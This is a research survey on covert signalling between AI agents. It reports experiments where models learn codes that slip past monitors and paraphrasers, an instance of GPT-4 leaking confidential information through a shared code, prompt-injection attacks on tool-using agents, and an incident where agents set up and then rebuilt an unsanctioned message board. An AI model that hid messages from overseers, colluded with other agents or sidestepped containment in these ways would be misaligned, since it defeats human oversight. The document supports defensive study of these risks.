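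Agreement was still 91% with 64 sentences that had a natural order, which is enough to send about 5 bits per message with no previous contact. Feedback helped much less with so many sentences. If the sender's code didn't follow the expected order, the receiver was right only 3% of the time after 24 rounds.

The models in these tests were openly asked to coordinate, and both could see the whole list of sentences. They had no such advantage with the bland inspection summaries, where a new receiver began at 25% even with the code that the models were most likely to expect. Shared expectations can replace negotiation when the possible messages have an obvious order, but much business prose has no such order.

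### The incident-response task

In a more realistic version, the sender writes its own messages. It works for a security firm and knows which of four network connections is malicious. The receiver works for the firm's customer and has to choose one connection to block. The sender must keep its finding confidential and write a 12-to-20-word summary of a public report that never changes. A monitor, another copy of Sol, reads each message next to the report and blocks anything that seems to disclose or encode the finding. The monitor doesn't see earlier rounds. The team scores when the customer blocks the malicious connection.

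Five models each played ten 60-round games as the sender, always with Sol as the receiver. The table gives Sol's accuracy at the end, then its accuracy when the researchers replaced the message with a standard reply or removed Sol's history.

| Sender | Accuracy | Standard reply | No history | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
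| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10% |

Sol's messages carried at least 1.88 bits each and Terra's 1.71. At Sol's rate, about 70 messages could in principle carry a 128-bit key. The average for Opus is misleading because the channel worked in only three of its games. Sonnet's accuracy was below chance because the monitor rejected most of its messages, and each rejected message counted as a wrong answer.

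The wording of the message carried the finding. When the researchers gave the receiver an update that Sol had written for a different finding, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 decisions. The differences in wording could be as slight as describing the team as "assigned" or "investigating". The monitor missed some faults, such as updates that added claims to the report or contained a recognisable code. But among the 228 Sol and Terra updates without such faults, the receiver still identified 220 findings with its history and only 63 without it. With Sol as the sender, the receiver needed only a record of the last eight rounds to reach 96% accuracy.

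The standard reply is an example of Lampson's masking. The public report never changed, so the customer didn't need a new summary each round, and using a fixed summary closed the channel. An operator can't use a fixed reply when each message has to contain something new.

The researchers also had another copy of Sol paraphrase the messages. Paraphrasing the final updates of finished games cut accuracy from 98.8% to 45%, which leaves as little as 0.14 of the 1.88 bits. However, in three new games where messages were paraphrased from the first round, the agents still learned to communicate and finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy, or roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message. The paraphraser also changed facts. In 45 of the 160 rewritten final updates, it described logs as under active review when they were only available or awaiting review.

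### Why a reward can be enough

The sender in these games has conflicting instructions, because the score rewards exactly what the confidentiality rule forbids. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, had already explained why such a conflict favours hidden signals. They divided an agent's objective into a main goal g and the conditions on reaching it, h, such as a penalty for collusion:

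J = g + h.

If collusion helps with the main goal, both open and secret collusion raise g. Open collusion lowers h because the overseer punishes it, while successful secret collusion leaves h unchanged. Secret collusion therefore gives the highest J. This argument doesn't assume that any agent wants to deceive, but it does assume that the agents can hide the signal. Motwani and colleagues doubted that the models they tested could do so.

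They also described a case in which the pressure on GPT-4 came from a user's request. The model had inside information about a company, had been told not to share it, and knew that an overseer was reading its answers. It refused to give investment advice based on that information until the user offered a possible code, based on knowledge they shared but the overseer seemed to lack. The model then passed the information on. This single staged scenario suggests that the model's refusal depended partly on whether it expected the overseer to notice.

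In 2025 Yohan Mathew and colleagues showed that hidden signals can emerge under training pressure. According to *Despite Instructions*, one of their two methods changed the models' weights, while the other left the weights unchanged and had separate learner models rewrite the agents' instructions after studying batches of results. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) attributes the signalling to misspecified rewards and notes that it could survive paraphrasing. The agents in *Despite Instructions* needed neither new weights nor new instructions.

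### Models with instructions to hide a message

In most tests of steganographic ability, researchers tell the model what to hide, and often how to hide it, so the tests don't show whether it would choose to hide anything. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 could coordinate without an overseer detecting it about 26% of the time. It agreed with a copy of itself on a simple code in 56% of attempts and on a complex one in 16%. They concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that time, but that abilities were improving quickly.

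In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) described current models' steganographic abilities as rudimentary. Models hid information much better when the researchers explained a method to them. A low score without such help may therefore reflect a failure to think of a good code more than an inability to use one.

*Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a 2025 MIT student project by Ding, Engels and Yang, separated the problem of agreeing on a code from the problem of concealing it. In one test, the sender had to encrypt a number with a key that the receiver also had, but each model chose its own procedure for using the key. After every round, both models were told only whether the receiver had recovered the number. With two copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate rose from 40% to 95% over 20 rounds. Agreement was harder to reach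 between Gemini and Meta's Llama 3.3. The encrypted numbers were in plain view, so the test did not measure concealment.

In another test, Gemini was instructed to hide a number in a summary of *Moby-Dick*, while a learner model proposed methods and revised them according to a reward. The receiver recovered a one-bit secret 91% of the time, and accuracy fell as the secret grew longer. If errors were equally likely in both directions, 91% accuracy amounts to 0.56 bits of information. The pressure to avoid detection was weak, because the task reward was a score of up to ten and a message that the overseer flagged as suspicious lost only one point.

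Later models hide longer messages. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 28 models to hide a sequence of numbers in an answer to an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits, 78% with eight, 29% with sixteen and 12% with fifty. Average accuracy across all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 models did worse than the older GPT-4.1, but they also refused more often, so their scores don't measure how much they could hide. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused the instruction and then partly carried it out.

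In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined what such scores measure. They had three smaller models from the main American developers each write 2,400 texts containing a hidden phrase, using six different rules for hiding it. They then asked each model to read the phrases back from its own texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded with 89% of its texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 59% and GPT-5.4 mini with 53%. A program that searched the texts directly found 168 hidden phrases that the models had failed to read. It also found 706 texts, nearly all by Gemini, in which the phrase could be recovered from patterns the instructions had not specified.

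Reading hidden messages was harder than writing them for some models. Given the same 158 texts, most of them written by Gemini, Gemini read the hidden phrase in 157, GPT-5.4 mini in 19 and Claude Haiku in one. In a separate sample, explaining where to look raised Claude Haiku's score from 5 to 57 out of 72. An overseer similar to Claude Haiku could therefore miss a message that Gemini reads easily, and its failure to find one would not be evidence that the text contains none.

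Recovery scores can also overstate how much information the text carries. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in four. In one example, the change produced a misspelling, and Gemini returned the correctly spelled phrase. A receiver that fills in likely words needs fewer bits from the text than the length of the phrase suggests. The random secrets in *Despite Instructions* avoid this problem because no value is more likely than another.

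It is much easier for a model to hide a message it already has than to work something out in hidden form. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, gave models a problem to solve step by step while they wrote an answer on another subject. Several leading models could hide values they were given almost perfectly without raising suspicion. When they had to calculate the values as they went, they got the first few right, but their accuracy then fell to chance. With direct training on correct examples, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn as hidden messages, and some models never learned it. A revised version of *NEST*, which covers 34 models, similarly reports that hidden reasoning helped less than writing meaningless filler.

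The one exception came when the visible task involved many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 then reasoned in hidden form, and its accuracy on the secret problem was 92%, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. In the same setting, Schulz and colleagues described a hidden format to a large Qwen model but rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model began using the format within 30 training steps. Agents' ordinary work also involves many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

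These results are only partly reassuring for a team of agents. A sender leaking a client's diagnosis already has the diagnosis, so it doesn't need to do any hidden reasoning. The difficulty of hidden reasoning mainly helps overseers who read how a model arrives at its decisions.

### Without an instruction or a reward

The evidence is thinnest for models that are neither told to signal nor rewarded for it. One control in *Despite Instructions* came close to this condition by leaving out the scores in 30 games between Sonnet and Sol, and the receiver ended at exactly 25%. With scores drawn at random from earlier rounds, it ended at 24%. The agents were still told to maximise a score, but without accurate feedback they did not develop a code.

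*Colosseum* (2026) compared agents prompted to form a coalition with agents that were not. The prompted agents' messages showed clearer signs of collusion, while the other agents mostly used harmless language. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), players of a card game could accept a secret channel to another player. Players who accepted used the channel to reveal their cards and promise not to challenge each other, and their rate of challenges fell from 98% to 31%. They were not prompted to make these promises, but they were competing, so they could still gain from colluding. They also labelled the messages as secret and did not try to disguise them. The experiment is therefore evidence that the agents were willing to collude, but not that they signalled covertly. Shah and colleagues found that innocent-looking text in a model's context can sway it without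 any agreed code, but they had searched for the most effective text.

A game designed to produce signalling can set a minimum for a channel's capacity, such as the 1.88 bits per message that the Sol pairs reached. It can't show how often agents would signal in ordinary work, because the designer chooses the reward, the feedback and the number of rounds. *Despite Instructions* illustrates how much those choices matter. In an early version that permitted signalling, all seven Sol pairs developed a channel. In another early version, which told the sender to keep the secret, only two of twenty did, though the two versions also differed in the report, the monitor and the feedback. The later incident-response task had the same confidentiality rule, and all ten Sol pairs succeeded.

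Estimating how often ordinary conversations contain a covert signal would require a large sample and a reliable way to recognise a signal. Even if a perfect detector found none in 3,000 conversations, an operator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations overall contained one. Real detectors are far from perfect. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) simulated 50 markets, some of which included sellers with a secret code. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages flagged none of the markets. A monitor that read every seller's messages wrongly flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

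Denamganaï instead proposes rewording a message without changing its meaning and comparing how much this alters the behaviour of the suspected partner and of an uninvolved agent. If only the partner reacts, the wording probably carried something private. The test misses codes that depend on what a message means. It also requires rerunning the agents' decisions, so an operator who has only stored conversations can't apply it. The main evidence from real use therefore comes from incidents that somebody happened to notice, such as agents leaving each other messages on shared infrastructure.

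## Tests of countermeasures and isolation designs

An overseer can clean the data and messages that pass between models, restrict what a message may contain, or design the system so that hidden information can do little damage. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but few report the residual capacity in bits. Most report how often a student still shows the trait or an attack still succeeds, and these rates apply only to the senders they tested.

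### Removing visible references to the trait

A content filter deletes training examples that mention a trait or openly show it. The developer loses only the deleted examples, which made up 23% to 38% of the answers in the owl experiments. Filtering works well when the unwanted behaviour has a visible source. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering as one of the few measures that hold up when someone later tries to restore the behaviour by further training.

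Filtering fails against lists of numbers because the trait affects only how often the teacher picks one acceptable number over another. Suppose a neutral teacher continues a certain list with 412 in 10% of cases, and an owl-loving teacher does so in 11%. The number is acceptable from either teacher, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has no basis for deleting it. Banning 412 would remove this difference, but the developer would first have to find it, and other small differences would remain. Cloud and colleagues conclude that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle". That seems right for filters that check single examples, but it doesn't rule out a statistical comparison with data from a teacher known to be free of the trait.

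Filters work better on prose because the examples that lean most visibly towards a trait also pass on more of it, as Shah and colleagues found. Deleting those examples should weaken the transfer, but the remaining ones can still pass on the trait. After Draganov and colleagues filtered their data, one student model still named Reagan in 96% of its answers about leaders.

The filter also needs protection. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, warns that an attacker could replace a filter with a less accurate one or interfere with its development. It also recommends keeping the filter's details secret so that attackers can't test their data against it. Secrecy slows an attacker, but it doesn't limit how much information the filtered data can carry.

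### Paraphrasing the training data

A developer can have another model paraphrase the teacher's answers, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Paraphrasing doesn't help with lists of numbers, because they have no meaning to preserve.

A model that paraphrases prose can become a new sender. Blank and colleagues had a Llama model that preferred tigers paraphrase Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and told it to keep the meaning. They filtered the results more strictly than they had filtered numbers. Students trained on the paraphrased text still came to prefer tigers, although the original text was unrelated to that preference.

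A paraphraser without the trait avoids this problem but keeps the teacher's choices of content. If a teacher that favours Catholicism names gold as the colour of joy, any faithful paraphrase will still mention gold.

### Clean data and agreement between sources

Mixing in clean data weakens a trait without removing it. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini et al., 2026) shows why a related method, which keeps a student close to several teachers at once, has the same limit. Suppose the original model names the panda as its favourite animal 2% of the time. A teacher trained on one vendor's data names it 10% of the time, and a teacher trained on another vendor's data still names it 2% of the time. The student closest to both teachers names the panda 6% or about 4.5% of the time, depending on how the developer measures closeness. Both figures are above the original 2%, so the student keeps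 part of a preference that came from only one vendor's data.

Their alternative keeps only changes that the sources have in common. The developer trains one teacher on each source's data, generates new answers to all the prompts by combining the teachers' probabilities token by token, and trains a fresh student on those answers. Under one of their rules, a token's probability changes only if every teacher has moved it in the same direction, and only by the smallest of those changes. The panda's probability would stay at 2%, apart from a small adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If both vendors' data taught the model to end its answers with a joke, that habit would survive.

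Narang and colleagues tested this with two sources. Both taught the joke habit, and each also included filtered number lists from a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher in total than the original model's. In another test, four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified about 87% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers.

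The method requires a training run for each source and another for the student, and all the answers must be generated again. Requiring every source to agree can also remove useful behaviour. The joke habit disappeared when one of four sources didn't teach it. Requiring only three sources to agree restored the habit in 104 of 128 answers, but the same rule let bad medical advice through in 36 of 80 answers when three of the four sources gave it.

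The sources' faults also have to differ. Narang and colleagues note that one actor could pose as several sources, and that they haven't tested sources that adapt to the rule. A more ordinary problem is that several vendors might generate their data with the same popular model and could then all pass on its traits.

### Choosing a student from another model family

Using different base models for the teacher and student usually stops traits from passing through numerical data. It does not prevent all subliminal learning, since the student that named Reagan had a teacher from another model family. *AI Integrity* is therefore too optimistic in treating a shared base model as a condition for subliminal learning in general.

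The main drawback of requiring a teacher from a different model family is that it limits the choice of teachers. A developer could no longer use its strongest model to train a smaller version of it, which is one of the main uses of distillation. Training on the teacher's probabilities would also be harder, since models from different families usually divide text into tokens differently.

### Screening data for its influence

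Data attribution estimates how much each training example pushes a model towards a particular behaviour. It uses gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on what the example appears to mean. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three such methods on number lists, with three small open models and three animals for each model. They ranked the data by estimated influence, then trained separate students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths.

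The best method, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. For a Qwen model that learned to prefer dogs, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset. A student trained only on the lowest-scoring lists named dogs less often than the original model did. EK-FAC separated the data much less clearly when the animal was an elephant. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, ranking whole lists made no statistically detectable difference, and the researchers found no consistent explanation.

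Excluding individual tokens from training worked better than deleting whole lists, probably because the signal is in a few tokens spread over many lists. Excluding divergence tokens worked better still in most cases, but identifying them requires teachers with other traits for comparison, which a developer who doesn't know what to look for may not have.

Attribution has a similar weakness. Weckbecker and colleagues calculated attribution scores from a model that had already acquired the preference, using questions whose answer was the target animal. A developer would therefore have to suspect a particular trait and train a model that shows it before screening the data. Madl's checks avoid that first training run, but none of them worked for the naturally occurring channels in language models.

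### Paraphrasing messages

An overseer can also paraphrase messages before another model reads them. An early study, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. In most of its tests, GPT-4 hid a message in its answer to a question, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker model because a paraphraser that can't read a hidden message is less likely to preserve it.

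The study tested six simple ways of hiding messages in answers to general instructions and maths problems. After paraphrasing, an answer almost always carried less than 2 bits of hidden information. Answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 characters, so 2 bits per answer is equivalent to 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte, and the paper gives the limit as 3. Without paraphrasing, the entropy of a Llama 2 model's answers to the general instructions was about 615 bits per kilobyte. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the quality of maths answers but lowered scores on the general instructions by 8%.

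The 3-bit figure is a measured rate, so a better code could exceed it. The calculation also counts a hidden message as lost unless every bit arrives. If a 30-bit message arrives intact 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1.2 bits, even if most of the other attempts get 29 bits through. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their method underestimates capacity. They also expect paraphrasing to be harder for program code, where a weak model may fail to identify which details it can safely change.

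Later results show that senders can adapt. In *Despite Instructions*, agents learned to send 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message past a paraphraser. Their messages were roughly 100 bytes long, so this amounts to about 8 to 13 bits per kilobyte. The paraphraser also got some facts wrong. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that paraphrasing works less well when the signal lies in the pattern of a model's reasoning, although a paraphraser designed for such signals can remove much of the signal.

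### Restricted interfaces

An overseer who needs an upper limit can restrict what the model may return. If a model may answer only with one of eight labels, it can send at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits per call.

This limit holds for any code and any model, however capable, as long as the receiver can observe only the label. If the model can also refuse to answer, there are nine outcomes and the limit rises to 3.17 bits. If the receiver can distinguish 16 response times, the limit rises by another 4 bits. The software around the model should therefore replace a refusal with a default label and release every answer after the same delay. A fixed delay is simpler than the random delays of the Pump or fuzzy time, and a program that sorts documents can usually wait.

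How much a model can leak depends on the number of calls as well as the number of labels. At 3 bits per call, 43 calls could carry a 128-bit key. If the operator allows at most 30 bits about a secret to leave the system, the model can answer only ten calls that involve that secret.

A form with several fields can be limited in the same way. A date in a given year, a yes-or-no answer and a whole-dollar amount below $1,024 can together carry up to 8.5 + 1 + 10 = 19.5 bits. A natural-looking comment of 20 tokens would add about 23 bits, at the 1.15 bits per token that Gaure and colleagues measured. If nobody checks that the comment makes sense, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it could add more than 300 bits.

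A model that can output only one of eight labels can do only narrow work. It can sort customers' complaints by subject, but it can't draft a reply. Even the 3 bits in one label can be harmful if they identify the worst fact in a client's file, or if another agent acts on the label without checking it.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

An agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The harm is again corruption of the receiver. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

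CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this division. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. The privileged model writes a short program that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the channel's contents and the address in variables that the privileged model never sees.
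3. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or blocks the step.

An instruction in the channel such as "forward all files to this address" can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything read the channel. The instruction might still lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can then refuse to send messages to an address from an untrusted source.

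This design follows Biba's rule that a trusted program should not read less trustworthy data. It also attaches labels like Denning's to individual values rather than to the agent's whole context, so reading one confidential file doesn't make everything the agent writes afterwards confidential.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, while performing comparably on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in task performance with teams of agents. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures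 occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when the data required one.

### When agents with CaMeL call each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that a team can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent gets a list of job applicants from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to Julie. Someone has planted text in the database with an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents handle the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The third agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step to its program that sends the email.

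The team satisfies Lampson's transitivity rule because all three agents are confined. It fails because text loses its label when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. In any team with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request lets that data change what the team does, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results on in their requests.

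Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool, and the variables keep their tags when they pass between agents. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo with teams of agents, using 949 attacks for each model and design. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer of the maintenance tasks than separate CaMeL agents did.

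Zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the test can't measure what CaMeL adds for that model. The argument from CaMeL's design is stronger evidence, since it also holds for attacks that nobody has tried, provided the interpreter tracks every dependency correctly.

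### Channels that CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL doesn't provide noninterference. If a program contains a branch, such as "if the report mentions a fault, call the engineer, otherwise file it", untrusted text can determine which action the agent takes. The text can't create a new action, but each two-way branch can carry one bit to anyone who sees the result, and ten independent branches can carry ten. The privileged model writes the branches, so the limit varies between tasks.

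Peters-Gill and colleagues report two further weaknesses that Garby, Gordon and Sands found. The interpreter can miss indirect copying, especially when the important assignment is in the branch the program doesn't take. The original CaMeL also retries after a failure, and because a policy can cause the failure, repeated attempts can reveal information. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the first weakness.

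CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks a program before it runs. It models all the program's possible paths and tests whether each one satisfies the rules. For example, it can reject a program that would disconnect a computer without first getting approval, whereas CaMeL would detect the problem only when the program reached that step. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing, which CaMeL's separate checks of each tool call can't naturally express. Like Denning's checker, it sometimes blocks a harmless program, because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

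### FIDES and the cost of human approval

A program written in advance is poorly suited to a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do list", where the next step depends on what the list contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planning model decide one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla.

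When a tool returns data that would restrict what the agent may do next, FIDES puts the data in a variable. The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The fixed format limits how much untrusted text can influence the planning model, as the eight labels do. The planning model can also open the variable, but then its whole context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions.

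FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies. Without them, some attacks succeeded against each design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so security depends on software that enforces the labels. FIDES with policies completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The extra complexity of its variables reduced task completion by 6.3% when the policies were off.

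Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that isolation designs complete up to 30% fewer tasks than agents without such restrictions. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because real agents without these protections ask a person to approve risky actions, while the benchmark lets them act without approval. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced this number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

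Prudentia tells the planner what the policies are, which reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can also ask a person to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once rather than approve each of the ten actions. This saves time, but one careless approval lets through everything in the email.

FIDES does not prevent the indirect copying that Denning's checker was designed to catch. Costa and colleagues say this kind of tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy", which covers data that a program copies directly but not information that someone could infer from the program's choice of action. They argue that this is enough to stop most practical prompt injection attacks.

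FIDES and Prudentia assume the planning model works for the user, which is a more serious gap when the model is untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues attribute the same assumption to CaMeL. CaMeL would still offer some protection if the planner didn't work for the user, because a planner that never sees a file's contents can't encode them in its program. But the planner could write a harmful program, which the policy would have to catch. The quarantined model does see the file, so it can hide information in the wording of any summary that the policy allows to leave the system. The tags wouldn't show the hidden information, because they record only where the summary came from.

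### Checking outputs against the declared model

Output verification compares each answer with the one a trusted copy of the model would give. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that it would leave an attacker who controls the server less than 0.5% of the text's information to carry stolen data. Stealing the model's weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day, which would give the operator time to notice.

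Checking answers is much faster than generating them again, because the trusted copy can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. This typically gives three to ten times the throughput. Operators can also check only a random sample. If they check 1% of answers and an attacker tampers with 500, the chance of checking none of the tampered ones is about 0.7%. Sampling therefore works well against the theft of a large file, but badly for an encryption key that fits into a single answer, which has a 99% chance of escaping the check. To protect small secrets, the operator would have to check every answer before it leaves.

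Harmless differences between graphics processors make false alarms hard to avoid. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would cause about five false alarms at 1%, while only about one such answer in 20 would cause any at 0.01%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. This flagged nearly every honest series of 250 answers but missed a simulated attacker who didn't know the random numbers.

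One proposed monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. Its score starts at 1, rises after a suspicious answer and falls after an ordinary one, and a score of 200 triggers an alarm. The adjustments are sized so that an honest server's score doesn't grow on average, which means the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring normal behaviour brings the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used for the measurements.

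The new monitor caught the simulated attacker every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. At the tested rates, and assuming answers of normal length, the attacker would have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits before being caught. That is a negligible part of a model's weights but enough to send a 128-bit key. An attacker who knows the random numbers is harder to catch. On one Qwen model, an attack that sent 0.03 bits per token went unnoticed for all 250 answers, which could have carried about 2,000 bits.

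Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't use timing or other side channels, that the checking server is secure, and that nobody can alter the logs. The method doesn't cover information that the model itself puts into its answers.

### Comparison of the measures

An upper limit in the table applies to every possible sender if the limit's assumptions hold, but a test result applies only to the senders and models tested.

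| Measure | Route | What remained | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Training data | Most of the trait in numbers; up to 96% of answers with prose | Deleted examples | Test results |
| Paraphrasing data | Training data | A preference passed on by the paraphraser; choices of content | Original wording | Test results; needs a trusted paraphraser |
| Mixing in clean data | Training data | A weaker trait | More data | Test results |
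| Agreement between sources | Training data | 0.55 points of excess preference | One extra model per source; some useful behaviour | Test results; sources' faults must differ |
| Different base models | Training data | Usually nothing with numbers; up to 96% of answers with prose | Fewer possible teachers | Test results |
| Data attribution | Training data | From almost none to most of the trait | A first training run; deleted data | Test results; inconsistent |
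| Paraphrasing messages | Messages | Under 3 bits per kilobyte in 2023; about 8 to 13 after agents adapted | Some quality and accuracy | Test results |
| Eight labels | Messages | 3 bits per call | No free text | Upper limit, if there is no other path |
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Untrusted text that reaches an agent with tools | No successful attacks with multi-CaMeL; choice of branch; permitted text | About 25 points fewer tasks completed in teams | Proof about which actions are possible, if the interpreter is correct |
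| FIDES | Untrusted text that reaches an agent with tools | No successful attacks in AgentDojo; indirect copying; permitted text | Fewer tasks completed, or more human approvals | Rules enforced by software, if the planner is trusted |
| Output verification | Answers from a compromised server | Under 0.5% of the text's information; everything the model itself encodes | Rerunning some or all answers | Upper limit, if the checking server is secure and there are no side channels |

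## Incident reports from AI laboratories

Experiments on covert communication can only test channels that researchers have thought of. In 2026, agents at OpenAI passed messages without being told to, through channels that nobody at the company had planned for. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports and from outsiders who examined what the agents wrote.

### A message board in a package service

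OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, often without internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal package service that many agents shared. In most of these runs, each agent was supposed to work alone.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the messages began during training. On May 12, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent didn't expect this to work, as shown by its written reasoning, part of which appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The next day, other agents began to find such notes, which gradually became a message board. The agents didn't have to break into anything, because the shared login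 OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them post.

The board was a storage channel because one agent changed what the service stored and another read it. It was covert only in Gligor's broad sense that policy did not allow it. The notes were in plain language, so anyone at OpenAI who opened the files could have read them.

An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI then took it offline, removed the shared login from new runs, restricted the requests agents could make, and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the messages as a side effect. The leaders handling the response did not yet understand that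 the board existed or why it mattered.

Evaluations resumed on July 7. By the evening of July 8, agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as directory names instead of in files.

### Why clearing the board did not close the channel

Erasing the messages reset the service's storage, but agents could still change and read it. OpenAI's repairs addressed the way agents had been writing files, but agents could still create directories. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix would list file contents and directory names in separate rows. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that creating directories required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages. As they understood it, the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

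Blocking new directories would not have been enough either, because one agent noticed that the service's cache showed which packages other agents had fetched. An agent could therefore signal by choosing what to install, as in the example of the consultancy with two rival clients. Separate copies of the service would again close the channel. The operator could instead fill a shared copy in advance and prevent agents' requests from altering it, although agents might still signal by slowing its responses.

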